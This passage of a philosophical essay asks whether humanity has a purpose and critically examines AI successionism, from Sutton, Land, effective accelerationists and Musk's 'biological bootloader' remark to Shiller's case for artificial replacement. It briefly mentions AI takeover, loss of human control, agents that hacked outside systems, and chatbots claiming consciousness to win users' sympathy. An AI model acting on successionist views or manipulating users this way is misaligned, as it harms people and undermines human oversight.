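Breeding is an exception. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, so herding is what sheepdogs are for. Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses. If machines spent a thousand generations breeding people for docility, docility would have a function, and perhaps the breed would too. Like Nagel's humans, those people would have a true answer to "What is humanity for?" but no reason to act on it. Functions that arose without a breeder are no more binding. A couple who use contraception frustrate the function of their reproductive organs without misunderstanding anything.

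If a function is a contribution to a larger system, a species can have one, but this definition is too permissive. Humanity contributes to many systems, so its function would depend on which one a biologist chooses to study. For example, humanity supplies the sewers and much of the food in the system that keeps brown rats alive, but nobody concludes from this that humanity is for the benefit of rats.

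Smarter machines wouldn't change any function that evolution has already produced. An artificial heart that pumped better than a natural one might make the natural heart unnecessary, but the natural heart's function would stay the same.

### Aristotle's characteristic activity

Aristotle also looks for a human function, but he doesn't mean a use that somebody has for us. His word, *ergon*, can also mean "work" or characteristic activity. He wants to know what happiness is, and he thinks the answer lies in what human beings characteristically do:

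1. For anything that has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A good lyre-player, for example, does well what every lyre-player does.
2. Carpenters and tanners have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so a human being presumably has one too.
3. Plants also grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, so neither growth nor perception is peculiar to humans. What remains is an active life guided by reason.
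4. So the human good is rational activity done well, that is, with virtue, over a complete life.

The second step is weak. Eyes have a function because they do something for the body, and carpenters have one because their customers want tables. It doesn't follow that a whole human being has a function, any more than a town must have a trade because everyone in it does. The third step assumes that what is peculiar to humans is also what matters most about them. Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that humans are also peculiar in making fire and in killing things for fun. The first step may confuse being good at something with having a good life, since a superb lyre-player can be miserable.

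The argument can withstand some of these objections if "function" means only the kind of life that suits a creature with human capacities. Reason affects nearly everything people do, including how they eat and bring up children, in a way that making fire does not. This weaker version gives reasoning an important place in a good life but does not prove that reasoning is what humanity is for.

Thinking machines seem to undermine the third step, since reasoning would no longer be peculiar to humans. But Aristotle already believed that the gods reason better than we do. Late in the book, he says it would be absurd for them to make contracts and return deposits, so they must contemplate, meaning that they think about what they know for its own sake. Although the gods do this better than any human can, Aristotle still wants people to do it. He tells them to make themselves immortal as far as they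 can by living according to the best thing in them, and thinks they are happy to the extent that their activity resembles the gods'.

Aristotle also says that those who know spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still inquiring. On that view, a mathematician who follows a proof of the Riemann hypothesis enjoys much of what is best in mathematics, even if a machine helped to find it. This doesn't console someone who thinks humanity is for making discoveries, because a discovery can be made only once, and if machines make them all, people make none. Aristotle's view also offers consolation only when people can understand what they contemplate. If a proof is too long or strange for any human to follow, people learn only that the theorem is true.

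Aristotle also did not think that people had to run the world to live well. "We can do noble acts without ruling earth and sea," he writes, and private citizens seem to do them at least as often as despots. By his standard, humans could lose first place and still live good lives. Complete disempowerment would be harder to accept, because Aristotle thinks that people are born for citizenship and that they need occasions to exercise virtues such as justice. People who never again decided anything important would have few such occasions.

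### A part in a larger process

Humanity might also be for something because the universe is developing towards some end that people help bring about. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that evolution tends towards greater complexity and, with it, greater consciousness. In his account, matter gave rise to life and life to thought, which now covers the Earth in a layer he called the noosphere. He expected minds to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He insisted that this union would make persons more fully themselves rather than dissolve them.

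The evidence for such a direction is poor. The most complex organisms have become more complex over billions of years, but most living things are still bacteria, and many parasites evolved from more complex ancestors. If life began about as simple as it could be, some of it would have become more complex even if evolution had no direction, because there was little room to become simpler.

Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, makes a different argument in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). He starts from fine-tuning, the finding that life seems to need physical constants within narrow ranges. If the force that binds atomic nuclei had been slightly weaker, there would have been nothing but hydrogen, and if it had been slightly stronger, there would have been almost none. Goff thinks that in a universe without purpose, it would be too great a coincidence for the constants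 to fall within the ranges life needs. He takes seriously the ideas that some laws of nature aim at a goal or that the universe itself is conscious, but he doesn't infer the God of traditional religion.

Many physicists and philosophers prefer to suppose that there are countless universes with different constants, some of which allow life by chance. Living things could only find themselves in one of those. Goff compares this reasoning to walking into a casino, seeing someone win a fortune and concluding that there must be many other players in the building. He argues that one player's luck is no evidence of the others. His opponents answer that the comparison leaves out a selection effect, because a casino visitor could have seen someone lose, while nobody could have observed a universe without observers.

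Even if Goff is right about fine-tuning, it doesn't show that humanity in particular has a purpose. We would expect constants that allow life whether the universe aims at human beings or at intelligent life of any kind. If we would expect them equally strongly in both cases, finding them doesn't favor either hypothesis. The same is true of the hypothesis that the universe aims at conscious minds, which might include machines.

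This is the sense of "for" in which humanity is most exposed to being superseded by smarter machines. If the universe is for producing intelligence, a superintelligence might serve that end better than we do, and humans would be one stage among others. Anyone who hopes to find meaning in a cosmic purpose should therefore ask whether fulfilling it still requires people. Nagel's point applies here too. Learning that the universe tends towards machine minds would not oblige people to make way for them, just as learning that it tends towards disorder does not oblige anyone to create disorder.

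### Purposes that people adopt

People can also give themselves a purpose. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization resolved to eradicate smallpox, and in 1980 they declared it eradicated. Eradicating smallpox was a purpose of humanity only in the sense that its governments had made it a common aim. Nobody had to discover this aim, and the governments could have dropped it.

No purpose has ever had everyone's agreement. If "humanity" adopts a goal whenever a few governments or companies announce one, most people will be assigned a goal they never agreed to. Adopting a goal gives a reason to pursue it only to the people who take part in adopting it, and perhaps to those they fairly represent. De Garis's Cosmists can dedicate themselves to building artilects, but they can't make that the purpose of the Terrans, who oppose it.

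For a purpose like eradicating a disease, better machines are good news because people want the result. Other shared purposes are activities that people have to do themselves, such as governing ourselves or keeping a language alive in conversation. A machine that took over these activities would end them, however well it performed.

Nagel (1986), in *The view from nowhere*, doubts the common suggestion that humanity's main purpose is to end suffering. Misery and injustice are bad partly because they keep people from the good things that life makes possible. He says it really would be absurd if all those good things were pointless and only removing misery mattered. So if machines helped to abolish poverty and disease, humanity would still have reasons to exist, and many more people would be free to pursue the good things that poverty and disease had kept from them.

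### Persons as ends

Followers of Immanuel Kant reject the assumption that people must be for something. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but wrongs the driver only by treating her as nothing more than part of the bus.

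Kant adds that anything with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. A faster bus can replace a bus, but a cleverer person who takes over a driver's job doesn't replace the driver herself, because her importance doesn't depend on how well she drives. If Kant is right, smarter machines would make no difference to what people are for, since people aren't for anything outside themselves.

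Kant's principle is a strong reason not to kill or dominate people for the sake of better minds, but it protects the human species less than it may seem to. By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to reason and set ends, wherever it occurs, so a machine that really had it would also have dignity and moral claims of its own. The principle is also about how to treat persons, and a species is not a person. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the species would end even though nobody had used anyone merely as a means. Someone who thinks that would be a terrible loss needs a reason beyond Kant's principle.

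### From "humanity did this" to "humanity may end"

Talk of purpose is most dangerous when it turns a fact about the past into permission to get rid of people. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has produced intelligent machines.
2. So humanity is for producing intelligent machines.
3. So humanity may end once the machines can manage without it.

Humanity has also produced cathedrals and plastic waste, so the first statement doesn't show which of these effects is the purpose. An effect can be impressive without being a purpose. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs cleared the way for large mammals, including us, but that wasn't what the asteroid was for. The second statement requires a maker who intended the machines, a history of selection for making them, a universe that aims at them, or an agreement to build them. Each of these needs its own evidence.

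The third statement doesn't follow from the second either. People throw away a match once it has lit the fire because it has no interests and nobody wants it for anything else, but they don't treat one another that way. The vaccinators who eradicated smallpox went on with their lives afterwards. Inferring that humanity may end requires assuming that it has no final value (value for its own sake), and no fact about its purpose could establish that.

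"May end" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people would do nothing wrong by choosing to stop having children, or that someone else would do nothing wrong by wiping them out. An old woman who says her life's work is complete may be ready to die, but she hasn't given anyone permission to kill her.

The opposite inference is just as bad. In *The Sirens of Titan*, the creatures who learn that they have no purpose start killing one another. They had learned only that they weren't for anything, so they could have gone on enjoying their lives.

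### The species and the single life

Whether humanity has a purpose is a different question from whether a particular person's life has meaning. A nurse may find meaning in caring for her patients and playing the cello without knowing what humanity is for. Her patients would still need her even if humanity had no purpose.

A purpose for the species wouldn't automatically give meaning to its members' lives either. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever been born, more than nine in ten of them before 1950, when there were hardly any computers. If humanity is for building a superintelligence, nearly all of them contributed at most very indirectly, by having children or growing food for someone whose descendants became engineers. It would be strange to judge their lives by that contribution.

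Machines could therefore defeat a purpose of the species without making anyone's life meaningless. If they made every future discovery in physics, most people, who were never going to make one, might carry on much as before. But a physicist whose life revolved around making discoveries might be devastated, even if physics had never been humanity's purpose.

### Fate, calling and choice

"Destiny" can mean what will happen whatever anyone does, what someone is called to do, or what people decide to make of themselves. Edward VIII was destined for the British throne from birth in the sense that law and custom called him to it. He was not fated to remain king, because he abdicated in 1936, after less than a year, and chose a different life. People can still reasonably ask whether he failed in his duty.

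A claim about fate is a prediction, and it needs evidence that no available choice would change the result. If smarter machines will replace humanity whatever people do, nobody has a reason or a duty to help, just as nobody has a duty to make the sun rise. Fate also needn't be good, since everyone alive will die and hardly anyone regards dying as their mission.

A calling, by contrast, makes sense only if people can refuse it. It also requires a caller, or at least a moral reason strong enough to create a duty. The International Theological Commission uses "vocation" to mean that God calls and people answer freely, without a ready-made plan from which to deduce what to do. Anyone who says that humanity is called to build its successors needs to explain who is calling or what makes it a duty.

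If destiny is a choice, nobody has to call humanity to it, but people must be able to choose. De Garis seems to have understood this when he asked his audiences to vote on building godlike machines, since there is no point in voting on fate. People who see destiny as a choice can't excuse what they build by calling it inevitable, and they have to defend it to everyone who would have chosen differently.

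## Is it humanity's destiny to build its successors?

When people in the AI industry talk about humanity's destiny, they usually mean fate. Like de Garis's Cosmists and Moravec before them, they expect machines to replace humanity, and they think economics, physics or the history of the universe makes this inevitable. Most also conclude that people should welcome the change, or at least not resist it.

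### Sutton's argument from power

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes claims he made in 2023, when he gave a talk on AI succession: machines might "displace us from existence", and "we should not resist". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later drew a fuller argument out of him in the interview *Richard Sutton*:

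1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.
5. So AI, or humans whom AI has augmented, will inevitably succeed us.

Countries can sometimes stop a particular technology without a world government. Countries that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and they have since phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes and gave no army an advantage, so a ban on superintelligence would be much harder to agree on and enforce.

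Sutton's claim about power is plausible when comparing species, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. It is less true among humans, where the cleverest people seldom govern because power also depends on ambition, allies, money and law. A superintelligence might gain power if it sought it or if people handed it over, but neither follows from intelligence alone.

His conclusion is also milder than his 2023 remarks. It covers humans who have enhanced themselves, and he told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad. Someone could accept his whole argument and still work hard to prevent the bad outcomes.

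Sutton also asks people to take the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, while designers understand what they build and can change it. He thinks we should be proud of starting this new stage. By his own standard, though, today's AI systems hardly belong to it, because engineers design the training process but nobody understands in detail how the resulting networks work. The universe also has no point of view. Sutton chose the stages himself, and an astronomer could equally list dust, stars and black holes.

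### Land and the momentum of capitalism

The English philosopher Nick Land reached a similar prediction through economics. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994, as quoted in d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. His position later became known as accelerationism. In the Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Vincent Lê explains that the name is now also used for white supremacists who hope that terrorism will start a race war and for technology investors who expect AI to make everyone rich. Lê, who has written a book about Land, thinks both groups have misunderstood him.

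Land's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition rewards firms for better machines, and the profits pay for better machines still.
2. This process follows its own dynamics, whatever people value.
3. It leads to a superintelligence that has no use for people.
4. So nobody can stop it, and nothing human will survive.

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, holds that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could. But capitalism depends on governments, which enforce contracts and decide what firms may sell. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) objects that AI is a political project of the state and a few large companies, not a product of neutral market forces. President Trump, for example, announced the Stargate Project, which aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. A government with the power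 to help AI develop can also block it. Land's argument is stronger where countries compete, because a government that blocks AI may give a rival the lead.

According to Lê, Land's underlying aim was to attack human narcissism, the belief that the universe revolves around people even though everyone dies and no human value lasts for ever. Perhaps the universe doesn't revolve around people, but they don't have to believe that it does to want their grandchildren to live. A universe that is indifferent to people is presumably indifferent to superintelligence too. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* calls accelerationism "far too optimistic" for assuming that history has a goal set in advance.

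Some of Land's followers in San Francisco want to bring on the AI takeover as fast as possible, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). If Land is right that nobody can stop it, it will happen whether or not they help.

### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

The investors whom Lê criticises call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. One of the movement's founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name "Beff Jezos" and based his case on thermodynamics. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes the main passage, which amounts to this:

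1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). Life began this way.
2. So the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this.
3. So people should help the process to accelerate and should not try to slow it down.

Verdon takes the idea of such rearrangement from the physicist Jeremy England. The word "exponentially" comes from a result associated with Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

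P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A burning match produces far more entropy than that, which is why burnt matches never turn back into fresh ones.

But the formula doesn't compare one future with another. A match would produce more entropy by burning than by lying in a drawer, but it can lie there for decades if nobody strikes it. England's own work also accounts for how easily matter can get from one state to another. So the formula doesn't show that the universe favours whichever future produces the most entropy, let alone one full of intelligent machines.

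Entropy is also a strange goal. If the Sun became a black hole of the same mass, its entropy would rise by a factor of about 10¹⁹, and everyone on Earth would freeze. Effective accelerationists don't recommend anything like that, so they must value something else. Verdon seems to value consciousness, which he has said need not be human. He doubts that humans are "the final form of living beings", because we are poorly adapted to other planets.

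Other members of the movement deny that they want to replace anyone. The investor Garry Tan says more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. Truthdig suggests such statements are marketing. This loose online movement may also simply have no agreed view.

### Musk's biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system and then has no further role. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts that by April 2025 he thought it increasingly looked as if they were.

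On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and several reactions to it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that humanity was building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) instead describes the post as a new version of an old warning from Musk, who still stresses the risks of AI.

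Musk didn't say that humans would or should die out, and his metaphor doesn't imply it, since a computer usually keeps its bootloader and needs it again at the next start. The future he expects would disempower humans without making them extinct. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that he expects people to lose control of AI within ten years but thinks the most likely result is extraordinary abundance for everyone.

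However, machines could meet Musk's condition for success even if no humans survived. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already concluded that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Musk called the bootloader's role unfortunate in 2014 but described how to succeed at it in 2026. Marcus read more into the post than Musk had written, but he was right to be alarmed.

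Arena goes further and treats the role as the purpose of human life, claiming that "man evolved to mine the silicon." It argues that a thing's purpose includes what it actually contributes, and that superintelligence will be humanity's most important contribution. But an important effect is not necessarily a purpose. For example, an asteroid cleared the way for large mammals, but that was not the asteroid's purpose.

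### Does evolution have a next rung?

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Kelly's objection to ladders of intelligence applies here too, because a "next step" implies a single sequence and evolution branches. Humans and chimpanzees, for example, descend from a common ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago, and neither species was the next step after the other.

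Some results of evolution recur. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so something would probably have flown even if birds had not. The intelligence to build computers has evolved only once in about four billion years, and a single case can't show whether that was likely. Chance can matter a great deal. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 nearly identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After about 31,000 generations, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present. The other 11 still hadn't evolved it many thousands of generations later.

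The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber finds comfort in a universal trend towards higher complexity. Milk poured into coffee shows why such a trend might not last. At first the two are separate, then they form intricate swirls, and finally the cup is a uniform brown. Entropy increases throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The universe's complexity may follow the same course, since the stars will eventually burn out.

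The case for a direction is stronger in technology than in biology, because people keep the tools that work and improve them. But that direction comes from what people decide to build and pay for, so we can't conclude from it that they have no choice.

### Predictions that help to bring themselves about

Rapid progress in AI is evidence that people can build superintelligence if they keep trying, but not that they must keep trying. But in an essay that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company to automate work, argue that people can only hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it.

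Each AI company can say something similar. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of building a superintelligence this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If one company drops out, the chance falls only to 59%, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference. If all five stop and nobody takes their place, the chance is zero.

The belief that AI is unstoppable also makes it harder to stop. A company that expects its rivals to keep building AI has less reason to hold back, and investors have more reason to fund it. In the same way, a sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Their prediction is correct, but the bank could have survived if they had left their money in.

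Musk told The Economist that there was a 10% to 20% risk of AI contributing to human extinction. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports his argument that nobody could realistically stop AI, so it was arguably better to keep building it and hope for abundance. Ekonomist adds that he would not want anyone to press a stop button even if one existed. If so, he would continue even if AI could be stopped, and he needs to defend that choice on grounds other than inevitability.

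Not everyone who builds AI accepts that superintelligence is inevitable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry in November 2026 to rethink that assumption, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Roy (2026) in *It's a Brave New World*. The bill may well fail, and other countries could ignore it if it passed, but those outcomes depend on political decisions.

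### From "inevitable" to "good"

In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, Sutton suggests regarding AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. He moves from a prediction to a recommendation without giving a reason. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals kept moving from "is" to "ought" in this way.

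Sutton could fill the gap in his argument by adding that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, but something inevitable need not be good, as death shows. Something natural need not be good either. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, and people were right to change that.

It can also make sense to resist something inevitable. Every patient dies eventually, but a doctor who gives one of them another 20 years hasn't wasted her time. People who expect machines to replace humanity can similarly try to delay that outcome or make it less violent.

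Sutton gave Patel better reasons than inevitability. He thinks humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. He also thinks people should not feel entitled to control the future, and that insisting it go their way is "kind of aggressive." Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries were offering. Anyone who builds a superintelligence also imposes a future on everyone else, so the charge of aggression applies at least as much to them.

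Sutton also says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession is inevitable, because people could refuse a voluntary change.

### Change is certain in the long run

Defenders of succession can drop the claim that it must happen soon. Mammal species typically last a million years or so, and in about a billion years the Sun will have made the Earth too hot for complex life. By then, our descendants will have become something else or died out. Even if the chance of somebody building a superintelligence is only 1% a year, the chance over 500 years is more than 99%. Defenders conclude that successors of some kind are almost certain unless we go extinct first, that we can only choose which successors we get, and that refusing to choose leaves the decision to chance or to someone less careful.

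This is the best argument for succession that doesn't depend on a cosmic plan, but the 99% figure assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If better treaties and monitoring halved that chance every 50 years, the total would never rise much above 50%.

People can also choose when succession happens. Truthdig points out that Verdon wants superintelligent machines as soon as possible, and the eventual end of our species doesn't justify that hurry. If humanity has a million years left, waiting 200 years to understand the machines better would take up 0.02% of that time. The wait would also spare everyone alive today from being replaced.

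Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the easy claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, then relying on the hard claim that the succession we will get if nobody prevents it is good. He adds that humanity could become much wiser before deciding whether it wants a handover at all.

The defenders are right that humanity cannot stay as it is for ever, but its successors could be biological descendants or people who have gradually changed themselves, as well as separate machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley want successors that are transformed versions of humans and reject replacement by separate AIs. If the choice of successor matters as much as the defenders say, that is a reason to take time over it.

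### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves a painful tension. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They have grown up with the idea that technology makes life better, and they may be sad that machines will outdo them. If they accept successionism, they can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. Successionism also draws on ideas that many people already accept, for example that prejudice is wrong and that parents should let their children go their own way.

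He expects the tension to be strongest in people close to AI development, and to grow as very capable AI gets nearer. He also suspects that chatbots help spread the idea, because those that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and resources from their users. He acknowledges that successionism is a less common way of easing the tension than believing the risk is small or that the good guys should build AI first.

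The account is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations from successionists and a general theory of how ideas spread, not with surveys or experiments. If researchers found more successionists inside AI companies than outside, the reason could also be that people who already liked the idea went to work there. Moravec held such views in the 1980s, when very capable AI was still far off.

Even if Kulveit is right about why people believe in successionism, it could still be true. He thinks it is false and dangerous, but for most of the essay he sets aside whether it is true. One commenter complained that he should have answered the successionists' arguments before analysing their psychology, and that someone could write a similar essay about the AI safety movement, since people who warn of catastrophe also get to be heroes.

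His explanation reduces the weight of successionists' opinions. If AI researchers would find the idea attractive whether or not it was true, then it is poor evidence for the idea that many of them believe it. Similarly, a shareholder in a drug company may be too eager to believe that its new drug works, which is a good reason to discount her opinion, but patients still need to look at the trial results.

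## Would it be good if better minds replaced us?

Some philosophers recommend supersession, or something close to it, on moral grounds, even if it isn't inevitable. Their main reason is that artificial minds might live better lives than people do.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons as follows:

1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
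2. People will be able to make artificial beings that fall in love and write novels as we do, but don't grow frail or treat one another cruelly. Their lives could be much better than ours.
3. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if they supported such beings.
4. Humanity could die out gradually, at little cost to the people then alive.
5. So once people can make such beings, they should arrange the extinction of the human race.

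Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation of humans could be much smaller than the last, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones. Those children would keep the last humans company. Shiller calls replacing ourselves the "good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't want to bar anyone from having a baby, and he leaves open whether people who refused to step aside would be doing wrong.

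Shiller defends the first premise with an example. Suppose people burn cheap coal and leave behind a much hotter world. Their choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it leads to a different set of people. Those people can't complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think burning the coal is wrong. He infers that we have reason to avoid choosing a future with much less well-being, whoever lives in it. He sees no good way to accept this while denying that we have reason to choose a future with much more.

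Another explanation is that burning the coal is wrong because each generation owes the next enough for a decent life. Wrecking the climate breaks that duty, but leaving a healthy planet to human children doesn't, even if machines would have been happier on it.

### A worked example

Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans or 20 billion artificial beings at a time. Suppose also that human lives score 50 points on average and artificial lives 90, where 0 is a life no better for the one who lives it than no life at all.

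| Use of the Earth's resources | Humans | Artificial beings | Total points per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for humans | 10 billion | None | 500 billion |
| Half each | 5 billion | 10 billion | 1,150 billion |
| Nearly all for artificial beings | 10 million | 19.98 billion | 1,798.7 billion |
| All for artificial beings | None | 20 billion | 1,800 billion |

If the 8 billion people now alive each lose 10 points because the human line is ending, they lose 80 billion points in total. Full replacement gains 1,300 billion points in the first generation, about 16 times as much, and the same again in every later generation.

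However, the last two rows differ by less than 0.1%, so anyone who thinks humanity's survival has even a little value of its own should prefer to keep the 10 million humans. Shiller concedes that keeping a "token number" of people would fit the spirit of his proposal. His argument therefore supports a much smaller humanity far better than it supports extinction.

### Where the argument can fail

Some philosophers think an act can be bad only if it is bad for some particular person. On a strict version of this view, a being that nobody creates loses nothing, so the 1,800 billion points give us no reason to create anyone. The 80 billion points that living people would lose do count, so replacement is a mistake. Accepting this view means rejecting Shiller's first premise, but it also has the unwelcome implication that the people in the overheated world have no complaint. It also gives no reason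 to regret the end of humanity if nobody alive minds it.

People who believe in rights can accept that the artificial world would contain more well-being and still deny that anyone may override people's choices to bring it about. A family doesn't have to leave its house because a happier family wants to move in. One commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an online essay about successionism, argues that anyone who says what makes beings valuable must be ready to find that something else has more of it. That may be true, but a right to go on living and have children doesn't depend on being the most valuable creature.

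Shiller accepts most of this, which makes his conclusion very hard to carry out. Suppose 99% of people choose to have no human children, while the other 80 million average three children per couple. This group grows by half each generation, and within 12 generations there are more than 8 billion people again. Humanity would end only if almost everyone agreed or if someone overrode the people who wanted to continue it.

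Other critics doubt that welfare can be added up across lives. If it can, 2 trillion artificial beings with barely tolerable lives worth 1 point each would be better than 20 billion with wonderful ones, because their total of 2 trillion points would be higher. Few people believe that. But rejecting totals doesn't answer Shiller, who could say that each artificial life would be better than each human one. The critics must also claim that the two kinds of life can't be measured on a common scale, which isn't absurd. If a computer runs two identical copies of a happy mind, it is unclear whether there is twice as much happiness or the same happiness running twice.

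Shiller also considers whether struggle and imperfection make lives better. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections help, even a gambling problem, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ideal mixture by luck. His answer to people who would rather improve humans is less convincing. He thinks it would be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolved for survival, and he points out that improved humans would still need farmland. But engineers train today's AI systems rather than building them trait by trait, and the agents that hacked into outside systems in 2026 had tendencies nobody had chosen. Anyone who learned to control which traits an AI develops might also be able to cure ageing. If the same technology raised human lives to 80 points, artificial lives at 90 would be only slightly better, and most of the remaining case for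 replacement would rest on supporting more of them.

### Artificial offspring and the meaning of our own lives

Shiller's fourth premise, that extinction would do living people little harm, conflicts with a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which everyone alive becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more children are born. Scheffler thinks most people would despair and find much of what they do pointless, because projects such as curing cancer matter partly for the sake of people who will live later. If he is right, even a gradual extinction would harm the people living through it.

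John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring* (2018), uses the same thought experiment to argue that people who want more meaningful lives have a reason to create artificial successors. He argues that our lives get some of their meaning from the lives that will follow them, and that those later lives need only be human-like, with similar values and an interest in carrying on our science, art and moral causes. Artificial offspring could meet these conditions, he thinks, and could survive longer than biological children because they wouldn't need oxygen and could endure interstellar travel.

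Danaher's proposal is much gentler than Shiller's. He claims no duty to create anyone, and he is happy for people to keep having children too. He appeals to what artificial offspring would do for us rather than to how good their own lives would be. He also insists that their abilities should lie within the human range or slightly beyond it, since drastically different minds might stop caring about our projects. His argument therefore doesn't support handing the world to a superintelligence.

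Danaher argues that artificial offspring could replace children as a source of meaning. He asks readers to imagine that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings who share our hopes, and that a catastrophe will destroy them 30 days after we die. He expects us to be as dismayed as if they were human. Perhaps we would be, but that wouldn't make the two generations equally good. A childless farmer may be desperate for his neighbour to take over the farm, even though he would have preferred to leave it to a daughter. A better test would be to ask people which generation they would choose if they could have only one.

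### Successors as insurance

Someone who rejects replacement might still want successors in case humanity dies out anyway. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) propose them as a fallback if, for example, runaway climate change or an incurable virus is about to make the Earth uninhabitable for people. They imagine humanoid robots that learn the memories, manners and character of particular individuals, much as the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* studies a sick girl so that it can take her place. The threat would have to develop slowly enough for people to build the robots. There wouldn't be enough robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whether to leave out criminals or the old. Lavazza and Vilaça would let machine learning do much of the work of selecting traits, but it seems people would then disagree about what the algorithm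 should select for.

Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the money for creating AI successors might be better spent on preventing human extinction. The successors would also be an unreliable fallback against a hostile superintelligence, one of the main dangers, which might want their computers for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors might defeat it. Erler replies that a friendly network strong enough to do that could presumably have saved the humans too.

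In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer that people can work on both prevention and successors, and that nobody should hasten extinction to make room for successors. But budgets are limited, so the choice partly depends on numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and a certain sum would cut it to 9%. Spending the money on prevention would save 1% of the future's expected value. If the same sum could instead fund successors that preserved a fifth of that value after an extinction, it would save 2%. If they preserved only a twentieth, it would save 0.5%. Unlike creating successors, prevention would also save the people who would otherwise die.

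Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious as we are but could still preserve some value. The robots could behave morally, remember what people did and perhaps restart life from chemicals, so that conscious beings might evolve again. Erler doubts that achievements are worth much if nobody ever experiences them. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we wrote a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. I suspect he is right that few would, but restarting life is different because conscious creatures would eventually benefit from it.

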